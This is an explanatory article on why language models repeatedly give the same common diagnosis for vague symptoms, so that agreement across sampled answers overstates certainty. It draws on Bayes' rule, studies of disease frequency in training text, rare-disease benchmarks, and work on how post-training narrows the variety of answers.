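# Base-rate overfitting in language models: why consistent diagnoses of ambiguous symptoms can hide uncertainty

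## The claim and the ideas behind it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can suggest a diagnosis when a user describes symptoms. Many symptoms fit several illnesses, so a useful suggestion needs some indication of how certain it is. A common way to estimate this is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers match. Base-rate overfitting is an informal name for a fault that would make this count misleading. The model keeps naming a common illness when the symptoms fit several, so its answers match even though the diagnosis is uncertain.

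The idea comes from *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), in which Ren, Zhan and colleagues compared 27 ways of estimating a model's confidence during medical consultations. In their example, a patient reports only non-specific symptoms such as fever. Ren and colleagues argue that because flu, a cold and pneumonia could each explain the symptoms, a model should generate all three with similar probability, and its repeated answers should disagree. Instead, they describe "the model overfitting toward more frequent conditions like flu". It then answers flu repeatedly and gets a high agreement score, even though almost nothing is known about the patient. Such patients are common, and *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) cites a survey of 32 American primary care clinics in which 13.6% of consultations lacked some clinical information.

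Ren and colleagues use the fever case to illustrate their explanation for why agreement scores performed unevenly across their medical datasets. The explanation is a plausible hypothesis, but they do not measure the effect of frequency. They do not vary how common an illness is while holding the symptoms fixed, or count how often the training text mentions each illness.

### Base rates, likelihoods and Bayes' rule

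A doctor seeing a patient with a fever works from a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings. Ideally, each condition on the list has a probability, which depends on its base rate and the likelihood of the symptoms. The base rate, or prevalence, is how common the condition is among the patients in question before anyone considers their symptoms. The likelihood is how probable the observed symptoms are if the patient has the condition. Hall and Round (1990), in *Bayes Theorem for the Clinician*, describe doctors intuitively weighing whether a disease is common and whether the findings support it. Bayes' rule combines the base rate and likelihood mathematically to give the posterior, the probability of each condition given both the base rate and the symptoms. Diagnostic uncertainty is the spread of that posterior over the conditions on the list.

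The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a condition are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. For flu and fever the rule reads:

posterior odds of flu = base-rate odds of flu × (probability of fever with flu ÷ probability of fever without flu)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

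Published figures give a rough estimate of how much a fever raises the probability of flu. *Development and validation of clinical prediction models to distinguish influenza* reports laboratory-confirmed flu in 9.8% of 3,288 episodes of acute respiratory infection. The base-rate odds are therefore 0.098 ÷ 0.902, or about 0.11. *The presence of fever in adults with influenza* cites a Finnish study of children aged 13 or under, in which 89.8% of the children with confirmed flu had a fever, as did 35.7% of a comparison group with respiratory symptoms. The likelihood ratio is about 2.5. Multiplying the base-rate odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 0.27, or a probability of 21%, which is about double the base rate but still well below one half.

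The two studies are poorly matched because one included both adults and children and the other only children. A different likelihood ratio would change the answer. *How are reasons for encounter associated with influenza-like illness* reports that eight Italian family doctors noted fever in 79.7% of 688 patients with flu-like illness and in 19.9% of 848 with other acute respiratory infections. That ratio of 4 would raise the posterior to 30%, but the ratio is partly circular because the accepted definition of flu-like illness includes fever. The base rate matters at least as much. If flu accounted for 30% of respiratory infections at the height of an epidemic, the Finnish ratio of 2.5 would give a posterior of 52%.

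### How a model's answers become an agreement score

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

That figure is the probability of a string of words. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that a doctor instead needs the probability that this patient has this disease. To test how far apart the two can be, they used the records of 660 hospital patients and asked two open models, both now well behind the best, whether each patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure. They derived a probability from the tokens for "yes" and "no". The base rates in the group were 43%,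 16% and 11%, but the models' probabilities always fell between 32.3% and 33.7%.

Because sampling involves chance, a model can give different answers to the same question. Agreement, also called self-consistency, is the share of repeated answers that give the same diagnosis. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) found that agreement rose and fell with accuracy on reasoning problems, and proposed using it to estimate uncertainty. Ren and colleagues apply the same measure to diagnoses, where several answers may be defensible.

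They also report one case in enough detail to compare an answer's probability with its agreement score. The patient has stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The model builds the word "appendicitis" from three tokens with probabilities of 0.3204, 0.9722 and 0.9999, which multiply to about 0.31. Of 15 sampled answers, 10 were appendicitis, three were acute gastroenteritis and two were viral gastroenteritis, so the agreement score is 0.67, more than twice the probability. The sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the procedure favours the most probable tokens, was 0.5, low enough to explain at least part of the gap.

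This case doesn't fit the fever example well. Gastroenteritis is much more common than appendicitis, yet appendicitis was the most frequent answer. Something other than a simple bias towards common illnesses must have concentrated the answers there, perhaps the way textbooks describe appendicitis.

### Should flu, a cold and pneumonia be equally probable?

In the fever example, suppose a clinic patient has a fever and no other known findings, and the true posterior is 0.45 for flu, 0.30 for a cold, 0.15 for pneumonia and 0.10 for everything else. Suppose also that fever is equally likely in all four categories. The fever then doesn't help distinguish them, so the posterior equals the base rates among the clinic's patients.

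For this patient, the three illnesses do not have similar probabilities, so Ren and colleagues' premise fails. When symptoms are vague, the probabilities depend mainly on the base rates, and a careful doctor also leans towards the common illness. The probabilities would be equal only if the illnesses were equally common, or if the symptom happened to cancel out the difference in their base rates.

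In family practice, the possible diagnoses for a common symptom are far from equally likely. *The Probability of Specific Diagnoses for Patients Presenting with Common Symptoms* (Okkes, Oskam and Lamberts, 2002) used diagnoses that 54 Dutch family doctors recorded between 1985 and 1995. Of 11,092 episodes that began with a cough, a symptom about as vague as fever, 32.9% ended with a diagnosis of a head cold, 2.0% with influenza and 1.9% with pneumonia. Medical papers call such figures pretest probabilities because they apply before any test. They are posteriors with respect to the cough, since they already take it into account.

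Fukushi, Ishibashi and Nago (2017), in *Final diagnoses and probability of new reason-for-encounter at an urban clinic*, counted four years of diagnoses at a family clinic in Tokyo. Flu was the final diagnosis in 15.4% of episodes in feverish children. Among those who also had diarrhoea, it was 7.0%, a likelihood ratio of 0.41. The cause of the fever remained undetermined in 9.5% of adults and 40.1% of the elderly. An older Japanese study that Fukushi and colleagues cite found acute upper respiratory infection in 58.5% of 142 fever cases, and flu was not among the ten most common diagnoses. They caution that the two periods are hard to compare because doctors in Japan have underdiagnosed flu.

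A model whose answers followed the invented posterior exactly would give flu in 45% of samples, so base-rate overfitting can refer only to flu answers beyond that share. To measure the excess, a researcher needs the true posterior for a defined group of patients at a given place and season, which Ren and colleagues do not supply for the fever case. If the model must name one illness for the invented patient, flu is the best choice, but it will be right only 45% of the time, so it is a mistake to treat twenty matching answers as near certainty.

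Flu may also not be a good example of a frequent condition, since colds and similar infections are far more common in the Dutch and the older Japanese records. A model that settled on flu might be following how often its training text mentions a condition, which can differ from how often patients have it.

### Errors that look alike

A model could answer flu every time for several reasons. It may have learned the wrong base rate. It may have learned the right base rate but give it too much weight relative to the symptoms, which is the reverse of base-rate neglect, the human tendency to give too little weight to how common a condition is. Or it may weigh the base rate and the symptoms correctly but vary its answers too little, so that a diagnosis with a probability of 0.45 appears in nearly every sample.

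Medical researchers already separate some of these errors. *Correlation between clinicians-assigned weights to findings and their diagnostic odd ratio*, a study of how doctors weigh the signs of heart failure, distinguishes errors in the pretest probability from errors in using likelihood ratios, either of which leads to a wrong posterior. The study does not cover too little spread across repeated answers, presumably because doctors are not asked to diagnose the same patient dozens of times.

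We can't tell these errors apart when fever is the only symptom. Suppose one model squares each base rate before using it, a simple way to represent too much weight, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For the invented patient, the probability of flu rises from 0.45 to 0.62. Suppose another model computes the correct posterior, then squares and rescales it. The probability of flu is again 0.62, because the posterior equals the base rates in this case. A model that had learned the inflated base rates would also give 0.62.

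A more informative symptom breaks the tie. Suppose the patient also has chest pain when breathing in, and this pain is six times as likely with pneumonia as with anything else on the list.

| | Flu, fever only | Flu, fever and chest pain | Pneumonia, fever and chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct posterior | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Base rates wrong or overweighted | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Too little spread | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.73 |

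A model with wrong or overweighted base rates still ranks flu above pneumonia, so its diagnosis is wrong. If the model instead has too little spread, it names the right illness but overstates that illness's probability. To tell wrong base rates from overweighted ones, a tester could state the correct local rates in the question. This should help a model that learned the wrong rates much more than one that overweights them.

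Published results rarely allow such a clean separation. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then a leading model, 100 times for the probability of pneumonia in a described case before any test. The median answer was 72%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 69% and 78%. The reference range was 25% to 42%. The model's answers were close to each other but far too high. Many of the 553 clinicians in the comparison also gave estimates that were far too high, and their median was 80%. The error could come from the base rate or from the weight given to the patient's symptoms, and we can't tell which from these numbers.

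A closer parallel to the fever example appears in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026). In it, OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-nano had to choose between two diagnoses on evidence that did not settle which was correct. It tended to choose the same one, with average stated confidence between 64% and 71% across three sets of nine trials. Yet it correctly judged whether the case needed more information in all 27 trials, so a model can favour one diagnosis and still give a usable sign that the case is open. This small pilot found convergence under ambiguity, but it does not establish that the model favoured the diagnosis because it was common.

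### The word "overfitting"

In statistics, a model overfits when it fits accidental noise in its training data, so it performs well on those data but worse on new data. Ren and colleagues use the word more loosely. If medical text often mentions flu, that is a real pattern that would also appear in a new collection of similar text. A model that relies on this pattern too heavily either gives it too much weight or varies its diagnoses too little. Training on more text of the same kind, a standard remedy for statistical overfitting, would not obviously help.

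"Base-rate overfitting" is not an established term and does not appear in Ren and colleagues' paper. "Base rate" is imprecise because a model trained on text learns from mentions of illnesses and has no direct count of patients. The phrase can describe converging too much on frequent conditions when the symptoms fit several. Neither the label nor a high agreement score for a feverish patient identifies which error produced the convergence.

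## How disease frequency in training text shapes a model's diagnoses

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. For each token, the model is penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. If 60% of the passages that describe a certain kind of feverish patient go on to name flu, the best prediction for such a passage is 60% flu. The share of real patients who have flu affects this prediction only by affecting what people write.

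Text frequency can therefore give a model the wrong base rates. The invented clinic patient with a fever had true probabilities of 0.45 for flu, 0.30 for a cold, 0.15 for pneumonia and 0.10 for everything else. If, per patient, writers mentioned flu twice as often as "everything else", pneumonia three times as often and colds half as often, a model that matched the diagnosis frequencies in this text exactly would give flu 0.56, pneumonia 0.28 and a cold 0.09. It would wrongly rank pneumonia above a cold, but 44% of its sampled answers would still be something other than flu.

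Real models learn imperfectly, and developers train them further after this stage, so researchers have to measure how closely the models' diagnoses follow the text.

### Counting mentions and counting patients

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure disease frequency in training text. It counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for six racial and ethnic groups and three gender groups in The Pile, an 825 GB collection of English training text. Comparing these counts with reality required the prevalence of each disease in each group, which official US statistics provided for only 15 of the diseases.

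They then tested which groups the models associated with each disease, without asking for a diagnosis. They wrote ten sentence templates stating that patients with a given disease are usually from a given group, and computed how strongly each model favoured the version naming each group. This produced a ranking of groups for every disease. They compared these rankings with those from The Pile and from the US statistics using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

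The text counts differed greatly from the real statistics. White people were the racial group mentioned most often with 87 of the 89 diseases, whereas Indigenous people often ranked first in real prevalence. Chen and colleagues focused mainly on Pythia and Mamba, two model families trained only on The Pile. These models' rankings had a tau near zero with real prevalence and usually a higher one with the text counts, especially for gender. Among other open models of the time, including Llama 3 and Mistral, no tau with real prevalence exceeded 0.35, and the median was −0.05. Further training on medical text or human preferences did not bring the rankings closer to real prevalence.

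The link to text counts is weaker than this contrast suggests. For race and ethnicity, the group a model ranked first was generally not the group mentioned most often. The match was no closer for the diseases mentioned most often in The Pile. The counting was also crude, since the "white" in "white blood cells" could count as a mention of white people. More importantly for the fever example, Chen and colleagues ranked groups of people within each disease rather than ranking diseases against each other, so their results can't show whether a model is more likely to diagnose flu than pneumonia.

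Newer models still misjudge how illness is distributed. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared the depression scores of 28,800 mental health patients simulated by four models with those in a US national survey. The simulated scores were too high in every demographic group that the survey data allowed it to check, by 2.8 to 5.5 points on a 24-point scale. Individual patients looked convincing, so the error appeared only across the simulated population. The comparison doesn't show whether the scores were too high because of how often the training text mentions depression.

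### Diagnosis by counting alone

A more direct approach is to diagnose patients from text counts, without a language model choosing the answer, and compare the results with a model's. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this with 719 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. Each question describes a patient and offers five diagnoses.

The method has three steps. First, GPT-4o extracts five short clinical concepts from the description, such as "double vision", and notes whether the patient has each one. It does not choose among the diagnoses. Second, a search tool counts how often each candidate diagnosis occurs in a training corpus, and how often it occurs within 1,000 tokens of each concept. Third, a formula called naive Bayes turns the counts into a score.

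The formula applies Bayes' rule with text counts in place of patient counts. Write C(d) for the number of mentions of diagnosis d, and C(d, x) for the number of times d occurs near concept x. The base rate of d becomes C(d) divided by the size of the corpus, and the likelihood of x given d becomes C(d, x) ÷ C(d). The method is "naive" because it treats the concepts as independent of each other once the diagnosis is fixed, which lets it multiply their likelihoods. With k concepts, the product contains C(d) once on top and k times underneath. After cancelling and taking logarithms, the score is:

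score(d) = log C(d, x₁) + … + log C(d, xₖ) − (k − 1) × log C(d)

Jia and colleagues also add 0.001 to every count so that they never take the logarithm of zero.

Because of the last term, a disease that is mentioned often does not automatically rank first. One question describes a woman with double vision, a drooping eyelid and trouble climbing stairs. The correct answer, myasthenia gravis, ranked first. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) was mentioned 337,568 times in the corpus, compared with 58,044 for polymyositis, an inflammatory muscle disease. ALS also appeared more often near "muscle weakness" (16,886 times against 13,024) and "double vision" (654 against 225). Yet polymyositis ranked second and ALS fourth, because a much smaller share of ALS mentions were near those symptoms.

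Text frequency still matters when the symptoms don't distinguish between the candidate diseases. Suppose one disease has ten times as many mentions as another, and each of five symptoms appears near the same share of mentions for both. The more common disease's five co-occurrence counts are each ten times larger, so their product is 100,000 times larger. Dividing by the fourth power of its mentions removes a factor of 10,000, which leaves a tenfold advantage. With fever as the only symptom, k is 1 and the last term disappears, so the method would choose whichever illness is mentioned most often near the word "fever". Text counts alone could therefore produce the preference that Ren and colleagues describe, although Jia and colleagues did not test such a case.

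On the exam questions, counting did about as well as models trained on the same or similar text. Counts from Dolma, an open training corpus, gave 46.7% correct answers, compared with 44.1% for OLMo 7B, which was trained on Dolma, and 20% for guessing. Counts from RedPajama, which imitates LLaMA's training data, gave 44.5%, compared with 47.0% for LLaMA 65B. Replacing GPT-4o with a weaker open model in the first step still gave 44.0% with Dolma, so GPT-4o's help doesn't explain the result.

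OLMo and the word-counting method had similar accuracy, and both were right on 24.8% of the questions. Two unrelated methods with these accuracies would both be right on about 20.6%. If OLMo made much the same calculation internally, the two should succeed on largely the same questions. Even the small excess may not come from a shared mechanism, because some questions are easy for any method. This is evidence against the view that models merely count words in this way, although a model could use the same statistics in a subtler form, for instance by recognising that "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" are the same thing. Both language models are small or old by current standards, because Jia and colleagues needed models whose training text is open to search, which excludes the leading commercial ones.

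Unjustified certainty can also arise without repeated sampling. When Jia and colleagues converted the counting method's scores to probabilities, the top answer's probability exceeded 0.99 on 27.4% of the questions, but only 59.4% of those answers were correct. One likely cause is the formula's independence assumption, which leads it to count nearly identical findings twice, such as "muscle weakness" and "diminished motor strength" in the myasthenia case.

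### Which conditions models name too often

If models simply favoured common illnesses, they would over-diagnose them in ordinary hospital records. In *Can LLMs Replace Clinical Doctors?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such patterns in 336,920 Chinese records, each with one of 193 diagnoses. They gave each record to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Qwen1.5-72B, which newer models have since overtaken, asked five times for the most likely of the 193 diseases, and kept the majority answer. They then compared the numbers of predicted and actual cases for each disease.

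The models often missed common but mild conditions. All three models consistently missed chalazion (a lump in the eyelid), menstrual disorder and refractive error, although each of these conditions made up about 1% of the records, twice the average for a disease on the list. The models tended to name more serious conditions instead, typically answering stomach cancer, for example, when the doctor had diagnosed gastritis.

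A ratio of predicted to actual cases can exceed 1 even when a model has the right probabilities. If 100 patients resemble the invented feverish one, a model that always names the most probable illness will diagnose flu in all 100, though only 45 have it. This effect inflates the count of the most probable condition, so it can't easily explain why the models chose more serious conditions over common mild ones.

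Text frequency might explain the error, since people presumably write far more about stomach cancer, per patient, than about gastritis. Or later training may have made the models more cautious. Zhao and colleagues did not count mentions in any training corpus, so their study does not establish the cause. They also found that the wording of a patient's record strongly affected the diagnosis. If the record mentioned high blood pressure, the models were likely to diagnose hypertension, even when the patient had come about something else.

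Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Rare Genetic Diseases From Facial Images Using Visual Prompting*, found that models' diagnoses were extremely concentrated on a few conditions. They showed three recent open models 4,746 photographs of people with genetic diseases and asked for 50 ranked diagnoses for each photograph. They called a disease frequent if their database held at least six images of it, so the label doesn't directly measure how many people have the disease. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in the list for 14% to 18% of images of frequent diseases and about 1% of images of rare ones.

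The first answers were even more concentrated on a few diseases. In one version of the test, with red circles drawn on suspicious parts of the face, the five diseases each model named most often made up 71% to 95% of its first answers, while the five most common true diagnoses accounted for 16.8% of the images in the frequent group and 4.2% in the rare group. Swapping in a different patient's photograph lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and the lists of candidate diagnoses overlapped about as much as the lists for two versions of the same photograph.

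The models evidently got little useful information from the faces. Without such information, a model's best guess is the most common syndrome every time, so repeatedly naming a few syndromes doesn't by itself prove an error. But Gemma-4-31B mostly named Williams syndrome and Cornelia de Lange syndrome, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly named Kabuki syndrome and Rubinstein-Taybi syndrome, so they can't both have been following the true base rates. The models may have named these syndromes because medical writing covers them heavily, and Song and colleagues propose counting publications to find out.

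### Common and rare diseases in newer models

Most recent evidence on disease frequency comes from rare diseases, where the differences are large enough to measure. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) drew 2,000 patients from a collection of published cases and grouped them by how common their disease is. The "less rare" diseases affect at least one person in 100,000, and the "ultra-rare" ones affect fewer. For each patient, every system received the same list of findings. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each system's first diagnosis was correct.

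| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2 | 4.6 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5 | 22.4 |
| Matching program, no language model | 31.4 | 25.6 |

The larger DeepSeek models narrow the gap considerably but don't close it. Jiang and colleagues did not test the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *MoBayes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also did much worse on rare diseases, and attributes this to how often diseases appear in training text.

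Ultra-rare diseases do not seem much harder to recognise from their findings than less rare ones. The matching program in the last row of the table compares a patient's findings with a stored profile of each disease, and it is only slightly less accurate for ultra-rare diseases. Its absolute accuracy is uncertain because the patient records and the disease profiles partly come from the same publications. When Jiang and colleagues removed every profile entry that a patient's own publication supported, the program's accuracy dropped but remained similar for the two groups, at 6.1% for less rare diseases and 5.2% for ultra-rare ones.

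A few famous diseases exaggerate the gap in accuracy between less rare and ultra-rare diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic disorder that causes tumours on nerves, accounted for more than a third of the less rare cases. When each disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases falls from about 40% to about 10%. They are still two to six times as accurate on these as on ultra-rare diseases, compared with roughly 9 to 25 times without this adjustment.

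Text frequency is hard to separate from prevalence because people generally also write more about the more common diseases in this collection. Jiang and colleagues could not see the models' training text, so they used the number of published cases in their collection as a rough substitute. When they compared diseases with similar numbers of cases, 95% of the gap remained, which seems to favour prevalence as the explanation. A second comparison, which paired individual diseases, gave a similar result but had only 13 pairs.

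Another benchmark, RareArena, produced a conflicting result. It contains nearly 50,000 diagnoses of 4,597 rare diseases, which its developers extracted from published case summaries, according to *DxDirector*. Jiang and colleagues report that the RareArena team found no decline in accuracy as diseases became rarer. Accuracy instead rose with the number of mentions of the disease in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Prevalence can affect a model only through its training data, so a direct effect of text frequency is the more plausible mechanism, but neither study has isolated it.

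The effect of disease frequency is easier to study when researchers know exactly what a model was trained on. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes a "student" model trained on diagnostic explanations, with a known number of training cases per disease. The student's average advantage over its "teacher" came entirely from the diseases with many training cases. On the diseases with the fewest cases, typically seven, the teacher was 1.6 percentage points ahead, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers did not deliberately vary the number of cases, their result concerns a later stage of training, and both models had low accuracy.

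Rare diseases can be hard for models to diagnose for reasons besides their low frequency in training text. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* reports that four models did well on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, but had lower, more variable results on a rare disease. The paper attributes this partly to the training data and partly to the need to combine findings from several organ systems. The models still struggled with the rare disease when they had all the information. Comparing only two diseases can't show how much each cause contributed.

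A case closer to the fever example comes from *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025), in which eight of ten models failed to diagnose scrub typhus, an infection spread by mites, in a patient with a fever. A preference for more familiar causes of fever could explain these failures, but a single case is weak evidence for a general rule.

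A model that can consult other sources need not base its diagnosis on such a preference. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025) introduced DeepRare, which combines a language model with specialised tools and medical references. According to LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection*, DeepRare's first diagnosis was correct in 64.4% of 163 difficult cases, compared with 54.6% for five experienced doctors.

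### When text makes rare diseases look common

The bias described so far is against rare diseases, but medical writing could also lead a model to expect them too often. Doctors publish reports on unusual patients and teachers choose memorable cases, while few people would publish a report about an ordinary cold.

*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares 360 radiology cases from a public teaching collection with 360 from the routine work of a Chinese hospital. Rare diseases made up 45.6% of the teaching cases and 8.6% of the hospital cases.

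The study tested ten models, including OpenAI's older GPT-4o and o3, and scored each diagnosis from 0 to 3. When the models had only the patient's history, nine of the ten did better on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching cases. For example, o3 averaged 0.60 on rare diseases and 0.37 on common ones. In the hospital cases, seven of the ten did better on common diseases. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Thinking, for example, scored 0.32 on rare diseases and 0.56 on common ones.

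One explanation is that the models had seen the public teaching cases, or similar ones, during training, but not the hospital's records, which had not been released. But the two sets also differ in language, in how much history they give and in their official lists of rare diseases, and only 31 hospital patients had a rare disease. When selected images were added, five of the ten models did better on rare diseases even in the hospital cases, perhaps because some rare diseases look distinctive on a scan.

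These scores measure how well a model recognises rare diseases in patients who have them. To show that training text leads models to overdiagnose rare diseases, Wu and colleagues would also need to count how often models diagnose one in patients with common illnesses. The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose models replaced mild conditions with more serious ones, though a serious disease isn't necessarily rare.

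Whether a model favours common or rare diseases too much may therefore depend on which kind of writing it draws on. The same model may lean towards flu when it answers a vague complaint in the style of a health website, and towards a rare disease when the question reads like a case report. No study here tests this by describing the same patient in both styles.

### Wrong base rates and unanimous answers

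Learning the wrong base rates fits the evidence on text frequency better than the other errors that could make a model answer flu every time. A model that overweighted correct base rates would shift every diagnosis towards the most common condition among patients. It would not diagnose something more serious instead of menstrual disorder, and two such models would not favour different genetic syndromes. This is an inference from the pattern of mistakes, since none of these researchers tested whether stating the correct local rates in the question improved the diagnoses.

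These studies also do not show that a model gives the same answer every time. Jiang and colleagues took one answer per patient from the open models they ran, always choosing the most probable next token. Zhao and colleagues asked five times but analysed only the majority answer, which hides how much the five varied. Song and colleagues repeated part of their test three times and reported how stable the overall accuracy was, but not whether each patient got the same diagnosis each time.

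Wrong base rates could make a model's answers nearly unanimous only if the rates were very wrong. For the invented patient, a model that followed the text would answer flu 95% of the time only if writers mentioned flu about 23 times as often, per patient, as the alternatives. A distortion that large is not absurd. In the Dutch records of patients with a cough, head colds were 16 times as common as flu, so text that mentioned the two equally often would over-represent flu 16-fold relative to colds.

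In at least one case, models agree far more than real frequencies can explain. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) examined which sex models assign to patients. Depression and generalised anxiety disorder are about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men, so a model that followed prevalence would make 60% to 67% of these patients female. Across prompts and repeated samples, all the models almost always made them female. The training text may exaggerate the real difference, but this consistency also suggests sharpening, in which some step after the model has learned these frequencies moves even more probability to the most likely answer.

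## Why repeated answers collapse onto the leading diagnosis

Frequency in training text can determine which diagnosis a model gives most often, but the model may still give others. If it assigned flu the correct 45% probability for the invented feverish patient, ten sampled answers would all be flu only about 0.03% of the time. Near-unanimous answers require sharpening, which concentrates probability on the leading diagnosis without adding evidence about the patient.

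Training on text works against sharpening because it penalises a model for departing from the proportions in the text. If those proportions were the patient's true probabilities, a model that matched them would have an average penalty of 1.8 bits. A model that instead gave flu 0.88, a cold 0.12, pneumonia 0.004 and everything else 0.0005 would average 3.3 bits, mostly because of passages naming an illness to which it had given a very low probability.

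*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer in 70% of samples on a certain kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the answer's probability on all such questions would reduce the penalty, so training should already have made this change if it is easy to learn. The argument holds only if the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing, which is plausible for a one-word diagnosis.

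In tests on mathematics and factual questions, models answered each question 50 times. Base models, which have had only the initial training on text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even small ones. Models with further training were often overconfident.

### What happens after the initial training

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through post-training, usually in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Preference training raises the probability of responses that raters prefer. Reinforcement learning has the model generate answers and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

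OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4's confidence on a set of multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but matched it much less well afterwards. The mismatch can be small on medical exams. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that among answers to US licensing questions to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right. But exam questions usually contain enough detail to identify one correct answer, unlike a case where the only known symptom is a fever.

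More recent comparisons also link instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, while calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 13.1%. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) examined wrong answers to trivia questions that a model could answer correctly when they were worded differently. About a fifth of these errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in one base model, while about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9 in its instruction-tuned version.

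The closest match to the fever example comes from outside medicine. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to choose among five options with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. They repeated the request 200 times at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, and got the first option every time. In a simpler task with a 70/30 split, swapping the two probabilities moved the answers to the other option, so the model was using the numbers but always choosing the more probable option. It could write out the correct probabilities when asked to describe them.

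Unlike this task, a diagnostic question doesn't include the probabilities. In another test that also left them out, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer opinion surveys as if it were a person they described. For 57% of the combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls.

They also compared models before and after post-training, using total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the requested probabilities. Always giving the first of the five options, for example, produces a distance of 0.60. Across three model families, the average distance was about 0.20 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned ones. In OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from every training stage, it rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement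 learning. More training on ordinary text and code had no such effect on a Qwen model. Post-training seems to strengthen an existing tendency, since the base models were already poor at some of the tasks.

Which stage of post-training reduces variety most depends on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed several versions of Olmo 3 through post-training and measured how much 16 answers to the same request differed in meaning. A version fine-tuned on reasoning written by two other models lost 62% of the base model's variety during fine-tuning. A version fine-tuned on broader data lost 38% at that stage and another 23% in preference training. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety. Some of this loss is useful because it removes wrong answers. On one programming benchmark, only 38% of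 the decline remained when the researchers compared correct answers alone.

Collapse is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give answers that are too varied for the task, and that supervised fine-tuning can move the spread of answers towards the target whether it starts too narrow or too wide.

Strong evidence from other tasks shows that post-training reduces the variety of a model's answers. But none of these researchers sampled diagnoses from the same model before and after post-training, so we can only infer that it contributes to unanimous answers about vague symptoms.

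### Preference training and familiar answers

Preference training could favour a common diagnosis even when raters have no medical reason to prefer it. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the loss of variety in models' answers to typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer familiar and predictable text. In 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to find a response more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability.

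Zhang and colleagues represent the raters' score as a sum:

reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Preference training looks for a model that earns a high reward without moving too far from the base model, and a second number, β, sets the penalty for moving. The best solution has the form:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

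If raters consider several answers equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving the base probability raised to a power greater than 1 and then rescaled. For the feverish patient, a power of 5 raises the probability of flu from 0.45 to 0.88. The order of the diagnoses doesn't change, so the illness that was most likely in the base model gains the most.

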